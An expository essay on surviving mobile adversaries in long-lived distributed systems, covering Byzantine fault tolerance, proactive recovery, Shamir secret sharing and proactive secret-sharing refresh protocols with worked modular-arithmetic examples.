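# Mobile adversaries and proactive recovery: limiting compromise in systems that run for years

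## Why does a fixed limit on faults fail for a system that runs for years?

In distributed computing theory, a mobile adversary is an attacker who controls at most a fixed number of a system's components at any one time but can move between them. Over a long enough period, the attacker may have controlled every component at some point. Proactive security methods are designed to survive such an attacker. Operators restore components to a clean state and replace their secrets on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a break-in. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the model with computer viruses in mind. A virus spreads between machines while administrators find and remove it, so the set of infected machines keeps changing.

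Research on mobile adversaries built on older work that fixes a number f, the fault bound, and proves that a system of n components behaves correctly as long as no more than f of them ever become faulty. This assumption is sensible for a computation that lasts an afternoon, but mostly not for a file service or a signing key that has to last ten years, because of where f comes from.

### Faults of any kind

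*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a 1990 tutorial by Schneider, defines a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. It then distinguishes fail-stop faults, which are mild, from Byzantine faults, which are severe. In a fail-stop fault, the component halts and the others can detect this. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours and colluding with other faulty components.

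The name "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In it, divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals, some of whom are traitors, can communicate only by messenger. A traitor is worse than a dead general because he can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. Designers accept this pessimistic assumption because they then have to guess only how many components will be affected, not what an intruder, a careless operator or a software bug will do.

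The standard way to keep a service running through such faults is state machine replication. A state machine is a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed, and not, for example, on the time of day. Several computers, called replicas, run the same program from the same starting state and process the same requests in the same order. Every correct replica therefore produces the same answer, and the client can compare answers. With three replicas and one of them faulty, two matching answers outvote the false one. In general, 2f + 1 replicas are enough for a vote on outputs when at most f are faulty.

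But that vote works only if the correct replicas all process the same requests in the same order. Suppose an account holds 100 and two requests arrive, one to add ten per cent and one to withdraw 50. A replica that processes them in that order ends with 60, while one that reverses them ends with 55, though neither is faulty. Getting the correct replicas to agree on one order while a faulty one sends conflicting messages is the hard part, and it raises the number of replicas needed from 2f + 1 to 3f + 1.

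### Why one faulty replica calls for four

One of three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and is misreporting a loyal commander's order, or the commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. Because he must obey a loyal commander, he attacks. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and obeys his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

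A fourth general removes the ambiguity. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander told them, and each takes the majority of the three values. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is not, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they get the same three values and reach the same decision, whatever orders the commander sent each of them. Lamport and colleagues extend the impossibility to larger numbers by a reduction. If 3f generals could tolerate f traitors, then three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing the parts of f generals, which the argument above rules out.

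With unforgeable signatures, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed, and Lamport and colleagues show that loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. But their result assumes that generals can tell when a message has failed to arrive. That is impossible on the internet, where a silent computer may have crashed, be under an attacker's control, or just be slow. Tolerating f faulty computers there again takes 3f + 1 computers in total, even with signatures, as Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, which made such replication fast enough for ordinary services.

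Their later journal article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, explains why four replicas can tolerate one fault. Suppose replicas A, B, C and D store a value, and at most one of them is faulty. The service cannot wait for four replies, because the faulty replica may never send one, so it must be able to proceed with three. A client overwrites the old value with a new one and gets replies from A, B and C, while the message to D is delayed. A second client then reads the value and gets replies from B, C and D, because A is slow. Only B and C took part in both operations. One of them may be faulty and return the old value, but the other is correct and has the new value.

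The same exercise fails with three replicas. Each operation has to proceed on two replies. The write reaches A and B, and the read uses replies from B and C. Only B is common to both, and it may be the faulty one. If it is, no protocol can recover the write, because no correct replica that answered the read ever received it.

If up to f of n replicas may be faulty, each operation reaches n − f replicas. Any two such groups share at least n − 2f members, of which f may be faulty, so the overlap is guaranteed to include a correct replica only if n − 3f ≥ 1. Four replicas therefore tolerate one fault, seven tolerate two, and ten tolerate three.

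The overlap is only guaranteed to contain one correct replica, which may not be a majority. In the four-replica example, the faulty replica and the out-of-date D would both return the old value, so a simple vote would favor it two to one. Castro and Liskov prevent this by having the replicas agree on a sequence number for every request and execute requests strictly in that order, so D cannot answer the read until it has carried out the earlier write. The client then needs only f + 1 matching replies, two in this case, because at least one must come from a correct replica.

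All of this concerns the number of faults, not their causes. If one software bug brings down every replica at once, a common-mode fault, four replicas are hardly safer than one, as Castro and Liskov point out. In their 1999 paper, they assume that replicas fail independently, and recommend different implementations, operating systems, root passwords and administrators to make that assumption more realistic.

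### Splitting a secret so that one theft reveals nothing

Replication keeps the answers correct but doesn't protect secrets. If anything, it makes them easier to steal, because a key held by four replicas can be stolen from any of them. Cryptographers have a separate tool for this, which Shamir (1979) described in *How to Share a Secret*. He starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no fewer. Doing this with padlocks takes 462 locks and requires each scientist to carry 252 keys, so Shamir uses a polynomial instead.

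A small case shows the whole method. Work modulo 11, which means using only the numbers 0 to 10 and replacing any larger result by its remainder on division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. Let the secret be 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and so hides the secret in the line 7 + 3x, as its value at x = 0. Three people each receive one point on the line:

- at x = 1, the share is 7 + 3 = 10
- at x = 2, the share is 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2
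- at x = 3, the share is 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. The first two holders have the values 10 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, so the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. For the holder whose share is 10 at x = 1, a secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven candidates. Each candidate fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope uniformly at random, so all eleven remain equally likely and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

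To keep the secret safe when f shares are stolen, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial of degree f, so that any f + 1 shares recover the secret. Shamir recommends creating 2f + 1 shares. If the owner loses f of them and a thief copies f of the rest, the owner can still recover the secret and the thief can't. The example above has f = 1, so it withstands one lost share and one stolen share, but not two stolen shares.

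### Static, adaptive and mobile attackers

A bound of f faults does not specify how the attacker chooses the f victims or whether that choice can change. Proofs in this field use different assumptions about both.

A static adversary chooses which machines to compromise before the system starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose them as the system runs. *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (Canetti, Damgard and colleagues, 2001) studies this distinction. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one replica at a time, the primary, proposes the order of requests. An adaptive attacker can watch the traffic, work out which replica is currently the primary, and break into it. A static attacker can compromise the primary only if it happened to choose that machine beforehand. In the usual adaptive model, however, a compromised machine stays compromised, and the attacker can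 compromise at most f machines over the whole run.

A mobile adversary gets captures back. When an operator cleans a machine, or the attacker abandons it, the attacker may take another in its place. Ostrovsky and Yung call the older kind of fault "stationary" by contrast, since the attacker they allow may corrupt every processor in the course of the system's life, so long as only a fixed fraction is corrupt in any one round. (Strictly speaking, static, adaptive and mobile are not three points on a single scale. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, treats adaptivity as one modelling decision and mobility as another. The mobile attackers that matter here also choose their victims as they go.)

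### What accumulates over the years

A service with four replicas that tolerates one fault can fail if an attacker breaks into one replica a year and keeps control of each. In the first year the attacker takes replica A, and the service still works correctly, as its proof guarantees. In the second year the attacker takes B. Two replicas are now faulty, so the proof no longer applies, and the attacker may be able to make the service return false answers or none.

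Adding replicas only postpones this failure. Against the same attacker, a service with 3f + 1 replicas fails in year f + 1, so seven replicas last until the third year and 31 until the eleventh. Each extra year requires three more machines, and each machine adds to the messages that the others must exchange. Because f is fixed while the number of captured replicas grows with time, an attacker with any steady rate of success, however low, eventually exceeds it.

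Rodrigues and Liskov, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*, compare the attack window, the time an attack needs to compromise more than f replicas, with the system's window of vulnerability, the interval within which the number of faulty components must stay within the fault bound. The system is safe from attacks that take longer than its window of vulnerability. If nothing stops faulty replicas from accumulating, that window is infinite, or at least as long as the system's life, and Rodrigues and Liskov conclude that an attack will eventually succeed. Shortening the window of vulnerability cannot protect the system if all the replicas share a bug that an intruder can exploit on demand, because the attack window is then close to zero.

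In reactive recovery, someone notices a break-in and repairs it. Schneider observes in his tutorial that a system may tolerate an unbounded total number of faults over its life if faulty replicas are removed and repaired ones added quickly enough. Suppose five replicas send their outputs to a majority vote, and two of them are faulty. The three correct replicas still win, but one more fault would leave two correct replicas against three faulty ones. If the operator identifies and removes the two faulty replicas before that happens, the next fault leaves two correct replicas against one faulty one, and the vote still gives the correct output.

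A Byzantine component can be hard to identify because it may follow its specification perfectly for as long as that suits the attacker. Rodrigues and Liskov describe a "lying in wait" attack, in which corrupted code behaves properly until the attacker controls enough replicas, and then all of them destroy their stored data together. During the first year of the example, there would be no wrong answer to detect. Castro and Liskov conclude in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* that recovery must happen whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

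The problem is worse for secrets. A thief who copies the share 10 in the first year and the share 2 in the second can compute the secret 7, even after losing control of both machines. Cleaning the first machine between the two thefts does not help, because the thief already has its share. The shares themselves have to change, as Shamir saw in 1979. The owner can draw a new polynomial with the same secret, and a thief cannot combine shares from different polynomials. Shamir wrote that frequent changes of this sort could greatly improve security.

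The remedy is to clean components faster than an attacker compromises them. If the operators of the four-replica service restore every replica to a known good state twice a year, an attacker who takes one a year will still have controlled all four by the fourth year, but never two at once. This is proactive recovery, and with it the fault bound has to hold only within each window of vulnerability. Castro and Liskov could guarantee correct service despite any number of faults over the system's lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas became faulty within one window, which could be as short as a few minutes in normal conditions. A limit per window is still necessary because faulty replicas can discard their data, and if too many do so before recovery finishes, the remaining replicas may have no good copy from which to restore it.

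## What can a mobile adversary do, and what must it never control?

Ostrovsky and Yung describe the mobile adversary as a player who places pebbles on a network of n processors. The adversary has f = εn pebbles, where ε is a fixed fraction, and at the start of every round it may place them on any f processors. Placing a pebble on a processor means corrupting it, and removing the pebble means that someone has found the virus and rebooted the machine. For example, with 100 processors and ε = 0.04, the adversary controls four machines at a time and can corrupt all 100 over 25 rounds.

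### The pebble game

The network is synchronous, meaning the processors work in rounds and every message arrives in the round it was sent. Each pair of processors has a private channel, and a broadcast channel delivers the same message to all processors. Each processor has a working memory, a supply of random bits and a read-only memory that holds a clean copy of its program.

The adversary reads everything in a pebbled processor, can overwrite its memory and random bits, and decides what the processor sends. It can make the processor flood the network, fall silent or follow the protocol. In each round, the adversary sees the messages that honest processors send to the pebbled ones before it chooses its replies. Its computing power is unlimited, so it can break encryption that uses a short key. Secrets stay safe only because the adversary has too few pieces to reconstruct them, as in Shamir's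 scheme.

When a pebble leaves a processor, the processor starts the next round in a fixed initial state, with an empty memory, a fresh copy of the program and new random bits.

The adversary also chooses where it is detected. An infected processor stays infected until the adversary removes its pebble, so an infection that never moves is never found. The proofs still hold because a permanent infection permanently uses one of the adversary's f pebbles. Detection is still needed to keep the number of infected machines down to f, because the theorems no longer apply if an attacker quietly holds, say, ten machines where the model allows four. Ostrovsky and Yung suggest using auditing software or a diligent system manager for this, but otherwise leave it outside the scope of their paper.

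So in the 1991 paper, machine recovery is reactive, and only the secrets change on a schedule. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues (2013), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, also leave open which machines to reboot. They mention rebooting a machine when a detector raises an alarm, or periodically rebooting a randomly chosen set. Random choice can't give a perfect guarantee, because it has a very small chance of picking the same machines every time and never reaching the others.

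### What has to stay out of reach

The adversary must not control the reboot. If a virus could alter the copy of the program that a machine restarts from, every reboot would reinstall the virus. If it could intercept the reboot command, it could fake a restart and stay on the machine. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore assume a trusted base consisting of read-only memory, which holds the program, and an input/output device that works even while the adversary controls the rest of the machine.

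Recovery must also be at least as fast as infection, or captured machines accumulate as they did in the four-replica service. Ostrovsky and Yung support this assumption by citing a study by Kephart and White of IBM. In that study, infections grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the machines. I don't think the study is strong evidence for the assumption.

The fraction of compromised machines must stay below the limit that the proofs tolerate, which the 1991 paper never computes. A virus that spreads like an epidemic is also easier to defend against than an attacker who picks targets.

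After a reboot, the machine's random bits must be new. Suppose its stored bits would make it choose the slope 3 the next time it shares a secret. A virus that read those bits before leaving needs only one share to learn the secret, because subtracting 3 from the share at x = 1 gives the secret. Ostrovsky and Yung say that a machine with an unchanged random tape becomes deterministic from the adversary's point of view. They require the machine either to generate each random bit when it needs it, for example from physical noise, or to replace its whole supply during the reboot.

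For machines without such a source, Canetti and Herzberg (1994), in *Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults*, propose a pseudorandom generator that the machines maintain together. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long sequence that looks random. In a later version, by Hemenway Falk, Noble and Rabin (2023) in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, each machine's neighbours send it random-looking strings in every epoch, and it combines them into a new key. The adversary can't predict the new key if it has missed even one of these strings. But this works only against an adversary with limited computing power, since an unlimited one could try every key.

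Private channels are hard to guarantee against a mobile adversary. Computers usually build them from cryptographic keys, which the adversary copies when it compromises a machine. After the reboot, the adversary can still use those keys to read messages sent to the machine and to impersonate it. The machine can't fix this by signing a new key with its old one, because the adversary can also use the old key to sign a key of its own. Hemenway Falk and colleagues call persistent trusted channels an "extremely strong assumption".

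In *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins* (Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg, 2000), the other machines certify the rebooted machine's new key. They agree on the public key and sign it with a signing key they hold jointly, and every machine can check the signature against a value in its read-only memory. Hemenway Falk and colleagues instead give each machine a small signing device, such as a YubiKey, that never reveals its key. An adversary who controls the machine could still make the device sign public keys for later use. Each partner therefore sends a new random challenge in every epoch, and accepts a public key only if the device has signed it together with that challenge.

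### Erasing locally, remembering globally

Machines must also be able to erase part of their memory. Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection against mobile viruses is impossible otherwise, and Ostrovsky (2002) summarizes the model in the slides *Virus Attacks* as "Faults move, but allow erasure". Without erasure, an adversary that visited four machines a round for 25 rounds would find in each one the share it held in round 1, and could collect the complete old set even if the machines had since received new shares.

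The earlier example, with the secret 7 and the shares 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11, shows what a machine has to erase. To refresh the shares, the holders add a random line whose value at x = 0 is zero, say 4x. This adds 4, 8 and 1 to the shares, giving 3, 10 and 6, which lie on the line 7 + 7x. A thief who has the first holder's old share and the second holder's new share has points on two different lines, and all eleven candidates for the secret remain equally likely.

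Now suppose the second holder erased its old share but kept the 8 it added. The thief subtracts 8 from the new share, 10, to get the old share, 2. Combining this with the first holder's old share, 10, gives the secret. Servers that follow *Pivot* (2026), a recent design for splitting a master key, therefore erase the old share, the received additions, and all temporary data from the refresh.

Erasure is difficult to verify from outside. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) surveys methods by which a device can prove that it has erased its memory. In one, a verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, leaving no room for old data. Until 2019, all the software-based methods assumed that the device had no contact during the protocol with an accomplice who could help it cheat. The 1991 proof doesn't require machines to show that they have erased anything,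 because only honest machines have to erase. It does assume that they really erase the data, and a nightly backup of each machine's memory would be enough to break that assumption.

If one machine chose the random line, an adversary on that machine would know how the old and new shares were related. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore have all the processors choose it together. They also hide each share, even from the processor it belongs to, by splitting it into n fragments and giving one to each processor. With 100 processors, a single secret becomes 10,000 fragments, 100 on each machine.

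A refresh is then a secure multiparty computation, a protocol in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing but the output. The inputs are the current fragments and random bits from every processor. The computation has three steps:

1. The processors jointly draw a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero.
2. They add its values to the shares, without any processor seeing a share.
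3. They split the new shares into new fragments and distribute them.

Every honest processor then erases its old fragments. Corrupt processors may keep theirs, but they have too few to reconstruct the secret, and the other old fragments no longer exist. The new fragments still encode the same secret.

To prove that the adversary learns nothing, Ostrovsky and Yung outline a simulator, an imaginary program that does not know the secret but produces messages and memory contents statistically close to those the adversary sees. The adversary could have run such a program itself, so it learns almost nothing about the secret from what it sees.

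The adversary can move its pebbles during a refresh. If a refresh takes c rounds, f pebbles can touch up to c × f processors before the old fragments are gone. The polynomials must have a high enough degree to keep the secret from that many holders. The joint computation uses a 1989 protocol by Rabin and Ben-Or that needs an honest majority, so c × f must also stay below n/2. If c were 10, a network of 100 processors could tolerate four pebbles but not five. Because c does not grow with n, the number of pebbles the network can tolerate is a constant fraction of its processors.

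For the same reason, the processors can't stop exchanging messages. In the example, an adversary with four pebbles visits 52 processors in 13 rounds without messages, enough to reconstruct the secret. According to Ostrovsky and Yung, this traffic doesn't help a virus spread, because the messages have a special form which guarantees that they carry no virus. That guarantee covers only the protocol, and a bug in the software that reads the messages could still let a virus in.

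### Restoring a machine after a reboot

A rebooted processor has lost its fragments, and the others have to replace them. Otherwise the network would have no information left once every processor had rebooted. But a corrupt processor can pretend that it has just rebooted, and if the others sent it old shares, for example, it would learn something new.

The solution is to send a processor that asks for help only its current legal state, which is the state it would be in if it had always followed the protocol. The adversary can learn this state by keeping a pebble on a processor and falsely asking for help, or by putting a pebble on an honest processor and reading the same state from memory. Either way, it uses one pebble in the current round to learn one processor's current state, so the false request gains it nothing.

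### Running programs that nobody trusts

The same machinery can protect ordinary programs, including malicious ones. In the 1991 system, any machine can submit a program for the network to run. The machines carry out each instruction jointly and store the result as a shared secret. They preserve the program's entire history, although each machine keeps erasing its old fragments of it.

When a machine reports a virus, the network returns its program to an earlier state. The network keeps a counter for each machine, which starts at zero when the program starts. Each alarm rolls the program back by the number of steps on the counter, but never past the program's start, and then raises the counter by one so that the next alarm can roll back one step more. The report may come from a virus, so the network also keeps the history that the machine reported as bad.

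If the adversary leaves the machine alone for long enough, the program finishes with the correct result. Only the machine that requested the program can tell that this has happened. The rest of the network can't distinguish its honest instructions from those of a virus.

A protocol needs no rollback if all the processors know it in advance and trust its software. They evaluate it one gate (a single elementary operation) at a time and refresh the shares after each level of gates. Each level takes a constant number of rounds, so the adversary can't reach too many processors before the next refresh.

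### What the theorems leave open

Ostrovsky and Yung state that a network can keep a database secret and correct, run untrusted programs reversibly and compute trusted protocols correctly even when some constant fraction of its machines is corrupt in every round. The overhead is polynomial, so the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The paper doesn't specify the fraction, which could be one in ten or one in a thousand, so an operator with 100 machines can't tell from the theorems whether the network would survive even one pebble. It is an extended abstract with proof outlines, and it defers the formal definitions and full proofs to a longer version. The main construction also assumes that the network has already shared a secret correctly, for instance through a trusted device or before the first fault. The paper claims that the results still hold without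 a broadcast channel, but agreement then takes constant time only on average, which can cause delays.

### Reducing the cost

According to Baron and colleagues, the 1991 protocol requires communication of at least C × n³, up to a constant factor, for a computation with C gates on n machines. With 100 machines, n³ is a million. By 2013, protocols for stationary faults needed far less communication, mainly because the machines prepared a large stock of shared random values in advance and used it up gradually. Against a mobile adversary, the machines must keep refreshing every unused value, which cancels the saving. Baron and colleagues instead have the machines generate these values shortly before they need them.

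They save more by packing many secrets into one polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can store other secrets at points besides x = 0. The machines refresh the whole block by adding a random polynomial that is zero at every point that stores a secret. With 128 machines, one polynomial carries 32 secrets. Averaged over a large batch, the communication needed to refresh one secret no longer grows with the number of machines. In the practical refresh protocol from *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995), it grows with the square of that number.

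Baron and colleagues' protocol still needs shares of shares, so that a rebooted machine can recover its share without exposing any other machine's. The machines check one another's work, and when one accuses another of cheating, the protocol treats both as corrupt because the others can't tell whether the accusation is true. A corrupt machine can therefore cause an honest one to be treated as corrupt, which halves the fraction of corrupt machines the protocol can tolerate, from a quarter to an eighth.

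They raise the tolerated fraction of corrupt machines again by replacing each participant with a committee of machines that jointly plays its part. The protocol then tolerates any fraction below one third with perfect security, or below one half with a negligible chance of failure. The required committee size grows with the inverse square of the gap between the fraction and its limit. The limits apply to each epoch, and a machine that is corrupt during a refresh counts towards the epochs before and after it. For computations with many gates at each level, total communication is now nearly proportional to C, apart from logarithmic factors.

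These savings depend on processing many secrets together. Hemenway Falk and colleagues reduce the communication needed for a single secret by having each machine communicate with only a constant number of neighbours. The neighbours form an expander graph, a well-connected network with few links. But the protocol that protects both the secret's secrecy and its correctness tolerates only √n corrupt machines per epoch, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 machines, √n is 100, or one per cent. Hemenway Falk and colleagues point out that refreshes requiring less communication allow shorter epochs, which give an attacker less time to corrupt machines.

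## How can a secret survive when every holder is eventually broken into?

Ostrovsky and Yung's 1991 refresh splits every share into fragments and runs a joint computation on them. In 1995, Herzberg and colleagues published a simpler protocol, in which each server keeps its own share and a refresh takes two broadcasts per server when nobody cheats. They wanted to protect secrets that an owner can't easily replace, such as the signing key of a certification authority, medical records, a will or the formula for Coca-Cola. If such a secret has to last five years and the servers refresh its shares weekly, a thief has about a week, rather than five years, to collect enough shares.

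"Enough" means f + 1 shares, where f is the fault bound (Herzberg and colleagues call it k). To destroy the secret instead, an attacker has to ruin n − f shares in one epoch, leaving too few good ones to recover it. With ten servers and f = 3, an attacker needs four servers to steal the secret and seven to destroy it.

### Dealing out zero

Three servers again hold the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7, modulo 11, with f = 1. Every server deals a random polynomial of degree f whose value at x = 0 is 0, and the refresh uses the sum of these polynomials, so no single server chooses the refresh line. Since f = 1, each polynomial is a line through the origin, and each server only has to pick a slope. Suppose they pick 2, 5 and 8. Each server computes its line's value at every other server's position and secretly sends it to that server.

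| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from server 1's line, 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from server 2's line, 5x | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Value from server 3's line, 8x | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum of the three values | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Each server adds the three values in its column to its old share and erases everything except the result. The slopes add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11, so the servers have added 4x although none of them chose it. All three lines are zero at x = 0, so the secret is still 7.

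A sum is uniformly random if one of its terms is uniformly random and independent of the rest, so one honest dealer is enough to make the new shares unpredictable to a thief who hasn't seen that dealer's values. *Pivot* also uses this fact.

A thief who steals server 1's old share, 10, and later server 2's new share, also 10, gets a flat line through the two points. Its value at x = 0 is 10, which is not the secret.

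### Why the shares of two epochs don't combine

The thief knows that its two points belong to different lines with the same value at x = 0, so instead of drawing one line through both, it could test each possible secret in turn. If the secret were 0, the old line would have slope 10 and the new line slope 5, so the refresh line the servers added would have slope 6. If the secret were 7, the old, new and refresh slopes would be 3, 7 and 4. If it were 10, they would all be 0. Each possible secret fits exactly one old slope and one refresh slope. The owner chose the old slope and the servers chose the refresh slope, both at random, so the thief has no reason to prefer any candidate.

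The general proof has the same form. It takes f + 1 points to fix a polynomial of degree f. The thief has f shares from the old epoch, and a guess at the secret supplies one more point, so each guess fixes exactly one old polynomial. With f shares from the new epoch, the same guess fixes exactly one new polynomial. The difference between the two is zero at x = 0, so it is one of the polynomials the servers could have added, all of which were equally likely. The argument extends to any number of epochs, even if the thief visits different servers each time and eventually visits all of them.

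Herzberg and colleagues state this as a theorem for a thief who reads up to f servers per epoch but doesn't interfere with them. If the servers exchange the refresh values in perfect secrecy, the thief learns nothing about the secret, whatever its computing power.

### Break-ins during the refresh

A thief inside a server during the refresh learns more than the server's share. Suppose the thief is on server 2, and server 1 sends server 2 the value 4. The only line that is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2 is 2x, so that must be server 1's line. The thief works out server 3's line in the same way and finds server 2's own line in memory, so it knows the servers are adding 4x in total. With a larger f, a thief on f servers sees f values of every polynomial, and the zero at x = 0 is the last point it needs to work out each one.

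This doesn't reveal the secret by itself, because the thief can compute either of server 2's shares from the other, so the two count as only one. But the thief can also convert any other server's share from one epoch to the next. If it stole server 1's old share, 10, the day before, it can add 4 to get server 1's new share, 3, and combine that with server 2's new share to find the secret.

Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server corrupted during a refresh as corrupted in both adjacent epochs. In *Method and system for a public key cryptosystem*, a patent application for the same method, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1996) add that it is very hard to tell an attacker who moves between two servers during a refresh from one who occupies both throughout. They think the stricter count makes little difference in practice, because a refresh is very short compared with an epoch.

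The window of vulnerability is thus one epoch plus the refreshes at both ends. In *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) point out that an attacker who corrupts f servers during one refresh must not corrupt any others in the epoch before or the epoch after if the secret is to stay safe. In the worst case, then, f is the limit for two epochs together. They had earlier proposed a looser rule that counted such servers only in the later epoch, but it fails because each server holds both its old share and its new one during the refresh. An attacker could read the share 10 from server 1 before the refresh and the old share 2 from server 2 during it, then combine them to recover the secret.

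### Checking a value without learning the polynomial

So far every server has followed the protocol, but a corrupt server can do damage without stealing anything. If server 3 deals 1 + 8x instead of 8x, every new share lies on a line that starts at 8, so the secret changes from 7 to 8. The other servers can't detect this from the values they receive, because the 9 that server 1 gets looks just as random as the 8 it would have got.

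Verifiable secret sharing lets the recipients check that a dealer has given them points on a single polynomial of the right degree, without showing them the polynomial. Herzberg and colleagues use a method that Feldman published in 1987, which relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Raising a number to a power modulo a large prime is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the exponent from the result.

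With shares modulo 11, the method can use powers of 2 modulo 23, because these repeat after exactly 11 steps. Server 1, whose slope is 2, publishes 2² = 4. To check the value 6 it received from server 1, server 3 computes 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. It then raises the published 4 to the power of its own position, 3, and again gets 18. The results match because (2²)³ = 2⁶.

If server 3 deals 1 + 8x, it publishes 2⁸, which is 3 modulo 23, and sends server 1 the value 9. Server 1 computes 2⁹, which is 6, and compares it with 3¹ = 3. The check fails. For a polynomial with coefficients a₁ to a_f, the dealer publishes C₁ = g^(a₁), C₂ = g^(a₂) and so on, where g plays the part of 2. Server j, having received the value u, tests whether

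g^u = C₁^j × C₂^(j²) × … × C_f^(j^f) (mod p).

Feldman's original equation has one more factor, g raised to the secret, which lets the dealer share a value other than zero. Without it, only polynomials that equal 0 at x = 0 can pass the check.

These checks weaken the guarantee of secrecy. Anyone can recover an exponent modulo 23 by trying all eleven possibilities, so real systems need very large primes, and even then secrecy depends on the thief's limited computing power. Herzberg and colleagues therefore prove only that, when servers may cheat, a thief who watches the protocol and breaks into up to f servers per epoch improves their chance of computing anything about the secret by at most a negligible amount. Feldman's method also publishes g raised to the secret, which reveals partial information. To avoid this, Herzberg and colleagues suggest either encoding the secret in a longer string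 or using a related scheme by Pedersen, whose published values reveal nothing about the secret.

The protocol also has to encrypt the refresh values, since it sends them over a channel that everyone can hear. Someone who records this traffic and breaks the encryption twenty years later could reconstruct every refresh and then combine shares stolen in different epochs. Pedersen's scheme does not prevent this. For a secret that has to last decades, the choice of encryption may matter as much as the length of the epoch.

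A later scheme by Stinson and Wei aimed to be secure against attackers with unlimited computing power, so its dealers couldn't hide their polynomials in exponents. To prove that a refresh polynomial had the value zero in the right place, each dealer published part of it. Nikov and colleagues recount that D'Arco and Stinson found a flaw: the published part revealed exactly what each server was adding to the part of its share that matters for reconstruction. A thief who had stolen a share once could keep it up to date from public information, as if the servers had announced the line 4x. The scheme was secure against an attacker who couldn't move between servers.

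### Settling accusations

Some misbehaviour is visible to everyone, such as a missing message, a wrong epoch number or two different messages from one server. But when a server sends a bad value, only the recipient's check of Feldman's equation fails. If server 1 reports that server 3 sent it a bad value, either server may be at fault.

Server 3 broadcast the encrypted value, so it is already public. To defend itself, server 3 reveals the value and the random numbers it used to encrypt it. Every server then encrypts the value again with those numbers and server 1's public key, and compares the result with the broadcast. If the two match and the value satisfies Feldman's equation, server 1 made a false accusation. Otherwise server 3 is guilty. In the patent application, a server that doesn't respond is also guilty.

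The attacker learns nothing new from this trial. Honest servers don't accuse each other, so at least one of the two parties is corrupt, and the attacker already knew the disputed value.

The honest servers must all agree on which servers cheated, because each leaves a cheating server's values out of its sum. If all of them leave out server 3's line, they add 7x instead of 4x, and the secret is still 7. But suppose server 1 leaves out server 3's value and server 2 doesn't. Server 1 gets the share 6 and server 2 gets 10, and the line through those points gives a secret of 2.

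### Restoring damaged shares

A server that misses a single refresh is left with a worthless share, whereas without refreshes it could be offline for years and still hold a valid one. A power cut at the wrong moment therefore does as much damage as an attacker who overwrites the disk. In their patent application, Herzberg and colleagues observe that refreshing shares without a way to restore lost ones improves security against some attacks and reduces it against others. An attacker could also alter one share per epoch, without exceeding the fault bound, until too few good shares were left.

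To find altered shares, every server keeps a list of g raised to each server's current share. In the example, the shares after the refresh are 3, 10 and 6, so the list is 8, 12 and 18. Servers can update this list without knowing each other's shares. Server 2's old entry was 2² = 4. The dealers published 4, 9 and 3 for their slopes. Multiplying these three numbers and raising the product to the power 2, for server 2's position, gives 3 modulo 23. Multiplying the old entry by 3 gives the new entry, 12.

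Before each refresh, all servers broadcast their lists, and the majority decides which entries are right. If an intruder changed server 2's share from 10 to 9, its entry would be 6 instead of 12, and server 2 would need a new share. Each server has to compute its own entry afresh from the share in its memory, because otherwise an intruder could alter the share, leave the stored list alone and pass the test.

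Suppose now that server 3 has lost its share, 6. Servers 1 and 2 could send it their shares, 3 and 10, but then server 3 could compute the secret. They disguise their shares first, by the same method as in a refresh, except that the random lines are zero at x = 3 instead of x = 0:

1. Server 1 picks the line 2(x − 3) and server 2 picks 6(x − 3). They exchange values, and the two lines together add 6 to server 1's share and 3 to server 2's.
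2. Server 1 sends server 3 the number 9, and server 2 sends it 2.
3. Server 3 draws a line through 9 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. At x = 3, the line has the value 6, which is the lost share.

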